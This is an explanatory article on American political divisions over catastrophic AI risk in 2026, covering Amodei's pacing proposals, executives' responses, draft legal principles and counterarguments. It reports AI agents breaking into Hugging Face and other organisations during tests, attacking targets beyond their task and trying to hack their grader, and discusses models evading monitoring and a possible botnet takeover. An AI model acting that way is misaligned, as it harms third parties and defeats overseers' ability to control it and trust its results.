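# American political divisions over catastrophic risk from advanced AI

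## What the dispute is about and how it reached national politics

American politicians and technology executives disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, whether companies should build it more slowly, and whether government should require them to. Researchers had argued about these questions for years, mostly among themselves. In one week of September 2026, less than two months before the midterm elections, the heads of the largest AI companies joined the argument, followed by the president.

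On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced on the social network X that he was leaving his job and the industry. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a thread quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He added that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

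Coxon's complaint was narrower than most headlines suggested. In the interview behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would eventually lead the company to skip steps in its oversight. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still owns equity in OpenAI. He therefore had no Anthropic payout at stake, which removes one reason to doubt his motives but doesn't show that his forecast is accurate.

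The next day a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Many accounts left out the rest of his reply, in which he said that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about the systems those models might help to build. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* included it. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement and covers ten years, whereas Coxon had spoken of roughly four. The exchange is good evidence of what some well-placed people believe, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is.

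On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI arm, endorsed it within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Members of Congress were already begging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to stay in session and act on AI. President Donald Trump responded on Monday by calling talk of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). The next day Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, appeared at the same Washington conference to demand restrictions on the industry.

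### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2023 is ordinary now. By extension, the term also refers to the companies that build frontier models.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale. Part of that risk comes from people who would use AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The rest comes from loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and the developers cannot stop them. Newspapers call this "rogue AI". Moody (2026) objects on Techdirt that the word "rogue" is an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding. He has a point, because loss of control requires neither malice nor consciousness. Developers train a model by rewarding it for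 success at tasks, and it can learn ways to succeed that nobody wanted. They could lose control of such a model if it is also capable enough to evade monitoring.

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds humans in all or nearly all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the phrase in a White House document does not necessarily refer to AI that exceeds humans.

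Most of the urgency in the debate comes from recursive self-improvement. Companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. A better model can take over more of that work, so its successor may arrive sooner and take over still more. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, employees of the frontier companies wrote that AI research could soon be automated and that the resulting acceleration was hard to predict, but they saw "a real risk" that capabilities would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. This possible acceleration explains how Hubinger can call today's models low-risk and still give such a grim estimate for the decade.

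Three proposals for dealing with the danger sound alike and differ a good deal.

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, while companies go on training and releasing models. People who favour pacing may mean different things by it. After endorsing Amodei's essay, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would protect the public from misuse of the newest models but would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies.

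A pause halts some or all frontier AI development until stated conditions are met. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants one as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the race allowed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) was a reply to Amodei, who had just called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

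A ban prohibits some kind of system outright, with no end date. Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause. People also use "ban" loosely to mean a pause. For example, Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports Coxon as saying that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

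The employees who signed the July statement asked for none of the three. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, in case anyone needs them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says the list of signatories is long because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down.

### Four questions that "pro-safety" and "anti-safety" run together

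Calling people "pro-safety" or "anti-safety" suggests a single scale with Amodei towards one end and Trump at the other. There are at least four questions underneath:

1. Is the danger real?
2. Should development slow down?
3. Should government compel companies to slow, or leave it to them?
4. Which government should decide: a state, Washington, or several countries by treaty?

Amodei at first accepted the danger but rejected a slowdown. In 2023 he signed a public warning that AI might cause human extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that proposals to slow down made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two developments in 2026 changed his mind about slowing down. From roughly the summer, AI advanced much faster,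 mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test. He also thinks researchers could now make use of extra time, because current models are capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice.

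Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July statement, which warned about losing control of AI, but he attached a comment saying that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked reaction to a crisis. A count of signatures would put him on the same side as Coxon despite his doubts about pacing.

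Whether AI companies should slow down is also a separate question from whether the government should force them to. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. The statement he signed asks for the government's help, so he was not ruling out a role for it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar distinction in a much less friendly way, daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for Washington. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the calls for rules were a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves, for example by burdening rivals.

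Sacks's dare assumes that a company that believes in slowing down can do so on its own. The signers of the July statement disagree. They wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If they are right, voluntary restraint could fail even if every chief executive in the industry wanted it. But a company that wanted rules to hurt its competitors would make the same argument. Vice President JD Vance expressed that suspicion when he told reporters that the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*.

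People can want government to act on AI without believing that it will cause a catastrophe. Some AI ethics campaigners regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that AI already does, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance, and want companies held to account for those harms. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* associates the AI ethics camp with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Trump denied the danger but, in the same series of posts, claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the AI companies.

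Supporters of binding rules on AI disagree about who should impose them. Bannon wants a national regulator and would cut China off from American AI. Sanders wants an international treaty with China. Altman called for both domestic regulation and an agreement between the United States and China, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*. Several states have passed their own AI laws, which the Trump administration has tried to override.

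### From the 2023 warnings to the summer of 2026

The first public fight over slowing AI development came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Musk signed it. No major laboratory stopped, and Musk launched his own AI company that summer.

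In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a more modest, one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who made modern AI possible. The signatories agreed that the danger was real and deserved attention, but took no position on how fast AI should be developed or what laws should govern it. This largely explains how the heads of three competing companies could all sign.

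President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training very large models to notify the federal government and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was so high that probably no model then in use had reached it. The order did not require companies to slow down or to get permission before a release. Republicans nevertheless promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

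Acceleration then became federal policy. Within days of taking office, Trump ordered agencies to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI. In February 2025 Vance told an international summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. By June the Commerce Department had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the White House published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

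The policy began to shift in the spring of 2026 because of cybersecurity. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos could speed up complex cyberattacks, and the administration started to consider an order on oversight of frontier models. The renamed Commerce Department centre signed voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. More than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter urging the government to vet every model before release. In May, after meeting President Xi Jinping in Beijing, Trump said the two had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". He issued his own AI order in June, more than 16 months after revoking Biden's.

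In early June, Anthropic called for slowing or suspending development, as NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) notes. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, and Anthropic soon admitted to similar break-ins by its own models at three organisations. Both companies paused some of their evaluations. The employees' statement appeared within days. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports it alongside Altman's remark on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The government responded in early August with a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* attributes the executives' change of mind partly to these incidents, which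 involved real systems, whereas earlier arguments had concerned hypothetical ones.

Little in Coxon's thread would have been news to people in the field. The break-ins were public, more than a thousand industry employees had already signed a warning, and another Anthropic researcher, Jon Benton, had quit about two weeks earlier, complaining that AI companies underinvest in safety. But Coxon's thread reached a huge audience, at a time when data centres were unpopular and legislators could see that the issue might win them votes.

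### Left and right

"Left" and "right" here refer primarily to party. The left is Democrats and the independents who caucus with them in the Senate, such as Sanders, and the right is Republicans.

"Left" and "right" also describe economic and social ideology. Economically, the left favours regulation of business and redistribution of wealth, while the right favours free markets and light regulation. Socially, the left puts more weight on equality and on changing inherited arrangements, while the right puts more on tradition, religion and nation. An American politician's party usually indicates their position on these issues, but it often doesn't indicate their position on AI, most clearly among Republicans.

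Sacks belongs to the tech right, the investors, executives and officials allied with Trump who want rapid AI development and few rules. Their position is standard for the economic right, with a strong emphasis on national rivalry. Bannon is at least as far to the right on nation and tradition, but he wants a federal regulator for a private industry, which economic conservatives have resisted for decades. He and Sanders are both populist critics of AI, who come from both parties and object to the industry's power over jobs, communities and government.

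Bannon's side also has a conservative argument that does not draw on Sanders. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* argues that people who want to conserve their institutions and way of life should be wary of any change this fast, whatever its source. The magazine counts Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson among the sceptics, and places the White House and much of the Republican party in Congress on the other side.

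## The case for slowing frontier development

Amodei runs one of the companies that would have to slow down, which is part of the reason people took his September essay seriously. His argument has four premises:

1. AI is speeding up AI research, so capabilities are growing faster than they were a year ago.
2. Models have already misbehaved outside the laboratory.
3. Safety work is not keeping up.
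4. An extra year or two, if researchers used it well, would greatly reduce the danger.

The evidence for the acceleration is fairly good, at least at Anthropic. In June the company disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, but a company can produce more code without making faster progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes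 para frenar la IA de frontera* reports, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. A doubling is still far from AI that designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

Amodei's main evidence of misbehaviour is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries about a swarm that is just as misaligned but more capable. He writes that within six to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is extrapolating from one serious incident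 and several milder ones. Whether he is right also depends on how fast defences improve, and he expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against other AI.

The claim that safety work lags is harder to establish, because AI can speed up safety research too. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says AI already helps with research on both developing and aligning models. The best reason to expect a lag is that models are getting harder to monitor as they grow more capable, as OpenAI's leaders reported in November. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thinks that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 and that monitoring might not keep up.

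Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. He would also spend the time on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), longer testing and "operational excellence", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A company that trained its next model more slowly but kept all its best people on capabilities would reduce the risk very little.

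It is also unclear where the second year would come from. Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He also says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, a slowdown in democracies alone could last a year at most. A longer one would require China to slow down too, or a larger American lead. This explains why he combines pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft.

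### Evaluators, companies and governments

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

Amodei starts with embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic promised them desks, badges, company laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. The evaluators report incidents and check whether the company follows its stated safety practices. They also examine how the company trains its models, whereas most outside testers see only the finished product. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

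Evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because an agreement to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators access without waiting for its competitors, and had begun working with them by November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but thinks the access has fallen short of what an employee would have. He thinks companies hold back, even when they mean well, because they have intellectual property to protect.

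The next step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked for government support, including waivers. He says companies should start setting standards voluntarily, without waiting for legislation.

Employees of the frontier companies had already asked for help with this problem in July in *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 of them signed. They said that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. For example, there is no agreed way to measure how fast a company is advancing or to verify that a rival in another country has stopped a training run.

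Senior figures also signed the petition, including Pachocki, Amodei, and the chief scientists of Anthropic and Meta AI. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Some signers wanted much more than the text requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

The last step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Here Amodei raises the possibility of an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement, though he accepts that compliance would be difficult to verify. He has since praised the White House for moves towards a much smaller measure, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

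### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed

Headlines presented the replies to Amodei's essay as a united front. The three executives endorsed rather different things.

Musk replied "Dario is right" and then reshared a July interview with *The Economist*. In the interview, he had proposed that competing laboratories, including Chinese ones, get one or two weeks to inspect each other's models before release and report any dangers to Washington and Beijing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*. Like the withholding of new capabilities that he suggested later, inspection could delay a release without slowing research inside the company. Musk therefore supports restraint in deployment, while Amodei is mainly concerned about the speed of development.

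Of the three, only Altman accepted both the goal and a specific measure. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and he promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The next day he added that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

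Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through". He connected it to his July proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Amodei, by contrast, wants to begin slowing down now.

Berkowitz wrote the day after the essay that it was not yet clear whether the executives agreed on what "slow" meant. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed independent evaluators but insisted that a handful of companies should not control the technology. Amazon did not support an industry-wide slowdown. "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Financial Express.

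### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, outlining a law that would apply to frontier companies but not smaller ones. By then Anthropic and other companies had signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* points out that Amodei's proposals go beyond the accord, in particular by covering models that companies use only internally. Anthropic has adopted some version of most of the proposals.

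| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release. They report serious incidents. | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators can block training, internal use or release. | Works with outside testers, who have no legal power to stop it |
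| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside assessors employee-like access. | Has begun |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one. A regulator can extend the wait. | Is trying a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | Regulators block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

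The speed limit is the most original of the five. During the wait, a company could use its new model for safety work but not for research on making models more capable. Human researchers would have time to study the model before it helped build its successor. With a 90-day wait, AI could help build a better successor at most about four times a year. The maximum would be six times with a 60-day wait and 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait. The limit would matter most if AI cut the time needed to build a successor from months to weeks, which is the situation Amodei fears. But it applies only to a "much more capable" model, so a regulator would have to decide how large an advance counts, and a company might try to avoid the limit by making many small advances.

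For the pacing principle, Amodei considers limiting computing power but prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. Computing power is easier to measure, but companies keep getting more capability from the same amount of it, so a fixed cap would gradually stop corresponding to any particular level of danger. He proposes no threshold values and would leave them to a qualified agency.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and may delay it further if safety work has not progressed enough. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of its capabilities work. It has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Scripps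 News also reports a pause in the general release of new frontier models, but WPXI and Diario TI mention only the training delay.

These measures put Anthropic at a real competitive disadvantage, since leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. But Amodei describes them as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them next year. He also admits that 14 days is much less than he wants the law to require. Anthropic cannot give an outside body the legal power to halt its training, and it cannot bind Meta or SpaceX. Amodei argues that AI needs compulsory rules, as aviation and medicines do, because one careless company could endanger everyone. The federal law he proposes would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

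Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the first two would change much. The major companies already test their models and let outsiders test them. A required risk report is useful when the company wants to be honest, but he can't see how a legislature would specify one that an unwilling company couldn't game. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and keeps another as its real policy. On this view, almost everything depends on the regulator's power to block a model and its willingness to use it.

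### Measuring a limit

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a measure for setting thresholds in an essay called "Perplexity and Intelligence". He wants developers to commit to common limits that they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), his example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

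Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on this on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its intelligence exceeded people's by too much. They want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and people's own capabilities grew, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

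Amodei worries mainly about speed and thinks that careful companies can make the risks very small. Altman and Brockman also worry about the level of capability, because they argue that good alignment would not be enough.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a passage of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

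perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625, which have a product of 1/16 and a perplexity of 2. Because lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity, and developers would agree not to go below it until they had met the conditions.

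Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that improves fairly steadily as pretraining improves, whereas models soon reach the top score on most tests. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ, would use it alongside other evaluations, and has promised to publish its own figures. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure.

Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ in what they can do and how dangerous they are. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

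Perplexity does not directly measure how far a model exceeds a person, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. A better measure would still leave other gaps in their proposal. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that didn't. They rely on agreement among companies and give governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants regulators with the power to block a model.

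### The case for a halt

The first argument for a halt is that pacing development gains little time. So far Anthropic has delayed one model by at least six weeks. American companies might be able to take an extra year, but even that would help only if researchers used it to solve a problem that Anthropic, by Hubinger's account, does not yet have a plan for.

People who want a halt can also use one of Amodei's arguments. He thinks extra time is worth having now because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If that's true, researchers could stop building stronger models and study the ones they have. Lifland's proposal to pause as soon as possible fits this reasoning, and Sanders wants to put a pause into law. Amodei's best reply is probably that stronger models will fail in new ways that nobody can study until those models exist. That is plausible, but it is also a reason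 to expect unpleasant surprises from building them.

Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's whole strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The company tries to stay near the front, adopt responsible practices and pressure its competitors to copy them. Amodei says this has worked in recruitment, because companies become more interested in a safety practice when people who turned them down say it was why they chose Anthropic. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies the extra acceleration.

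Amodei rejects a halt because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are very large, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Mowshowitz replies that the American lead is large enough to make the worry about China manageable. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would discover in time that it wasn't.

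The two sides are closer on policy than this exchange suggests. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism to allow a globally coordinated pause. A regulator applying Amodei's fifth principle could also pause a single company by stopping it from training a model until the model's safety improved. The two sides differ mostly over the burden of proof. Supporters of pacing would let development continue unless someone shows that a model's capabilities have exceeded its safeguards, while supporters of a halt would stop it until someone shows that continuing is safe.

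Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer a question from another blogger, Scott Alexander, about whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei said yes, the dispute would be about China and verification, and progress on a treaty could settle much of it. Mowshowitz presumes he would say no. In that case, even with a perfect treaty, they would still disagree about whether the benefits of AI can wait and how far to trust a company to recognise that it should stop.

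## The case for moving fast

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, opposes slowing the technology's development. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and called those deaths a form of murder.

Opponents of a slowdown make three other arguments, though most opponents rely on only one or two of the four. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says safety is an engineering problem that companies solve by building and testing. He and Andreessen say that forecasts of doom lack a scientific basis. David Sacks and Donald Trump say that technological leadership is national power, which a country gives away by slowing down. Some of the four arguments fail if the risk of catastrophe is large, but others might still hold.

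### What a year of delay costs

The argument about lives is stronger than the word "murder" makes it sound. If AI speeds up medical research, it will save lives, and if that research comes a year later, the people it would have saved in that year will die. Delay also postpones whatever wealth AI would create. Amodei accepts most of this. In his September essay, he says AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He and Andreessen agree that delay does harm, but disagree about whether it is worth that harm.

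Some rough arithmetic helps here. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. Suppose, very generously to Andreessen, that advanced AI will eventually prevent all of those deaths, and that pacing postpones this by one year. The delay costs 60 million lives, while extinction would cost 8 billion. The delay therefore saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

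60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

If AI prevented only one death in ten, the break-even point would fall to 0.075 percentage points. These figures would be higher if they included other benefits of AI and lower if they included future generations.

If the risk is above 10% over a decade, as Evan Hubinger estimates, a year of safety work that removed a tenth of it would easily be worth the delay, but someone who puts the risk at one in a million would find even a day's delay too long. Andreessen's argument therefore holds only if the risk is small or a slowdown would do little to reduce it. He thinks the risk is small. In a 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", he described AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, and called the idea that it might decide to kill us superstitious.

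The argument also holds only if the benefits depend on the next frontier model. Companies could slow the training of stronger models and still apply today's models to medicine. Amodei conceded in August that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (Fortune, 2026). If the benefits are late because hospitals and laboratories are slow to adopt AI, a more capable model might not deliver them much sooner.

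### Safety as an engineering problem

On 15 September Amodei and Huang spoke in the same keynote at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Amodei argued for slowing down. Huang, speaking later, said, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," according to The Next Web's *We don’t need any new laws* (2026).

Huang reasoned that people can control AI because it is a computing system, however complicated, and people built its hardware and software. He rejected an OpenAI researcher's description of AI as an alien mind. In his view, companies already have commercial reasons not to release things that don't work, and they should hold back any product they aren't sure is safe. He called the choice between speed and safety a false one and told companies to run as fast as they can, but to pause if they ever feel that the company is out of control. Infobae's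 *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026) points out that this view suits Nvidia, whose growth depends on selling more AI systems. When CBS asked about his incentives, Huang answered that Nvidia would lose value if the industry deployed AI unsafely.

Huang opposes blanket safety regulation of AI, but he did not mean "no new laws" absolutely. Later that week, at a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles, he said lawmakers should regulate products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). He has since said that he would add rules for self-driving cars if any were missing.

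Huang says Nvidia devotes 80% of its research and development to verification, which means checking that a design works as intended. He thinks AI companies spend about 80% on capabilities and 20% on safety evaluation, and that they should gradually reverse the proportions, according to 董, in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. On this view, safety research is part of making AI better, and a technology has to be safe to count as advanced.

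If AI companies took this advice, they would probably slow down. A company that cut capabilities from 80% of a fixed budget to 20% would reduce that work by three-quarters, far more than Anthropic has by moving some of its staff. So Huang may want as much safety work as Amodei does, but he doesn't want a regulator to require it or competitors to agree on it.

The comparison with chips has a weakness. Nvidia's engineers can check a chip against a detailed specification of what it should do. Nobody has written a comparable specification for an agent that can use a computer to do almost anything, so it is much harder to know when verification is finished.

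Ezra Klein found another weakness in Huang's argument when he interviewed him for a *New York Times* podcast released on 23 September. Huang had compared AI to a robotaxi, which he said no company should sell until it drives safely. Klein replied that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not on sale, as Clubic's *IA dangereuses* recounts. The break-in happened during testing, so a rule against releasing unsafe products would not have prevented it.

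Huang said that a laboratory in that position must find out what went wrong and change how it tests. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* quotes him as saying that if a company told him it had no way to contain its experiments, then "we have to shut the labs down". Amodei has never proposed anything that drastic. Huang can be relaxed about speed because he is confident about containment, and someone who lost that confidence could use his reasoning to argue for a halt.

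The engineering argument can therefore hold even if the risk is large, since engineers work with very dangerous things. But it requires failures to show up early, while they are still small enough to survive and learn from. The Hugging Face break-in fits that pattern well, since it did little damage and led OpenAI to change its practices. Amodei worries that a more capable system might fail on a scale that leaves less opportunity to learn.

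It also requires companies to stop when they should. When Klein asked about competitive pressure, Huang rejected the idea that it leaves companies no choice. "These are companies with agency," he said. Klein countered with the 2008 financial crisis, when banks took ruinous risks despite being legally liable for what they did. Huang does support independent auditors, as *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) notes. Auditors could catch a company that was fooling itself, but they can't make it stop without legal powers.

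### Zero per cent

Three days after Dreamforce, Huang responded to Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade. "There is 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world," he said of 2030, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He said it was irresponsible to scare people.

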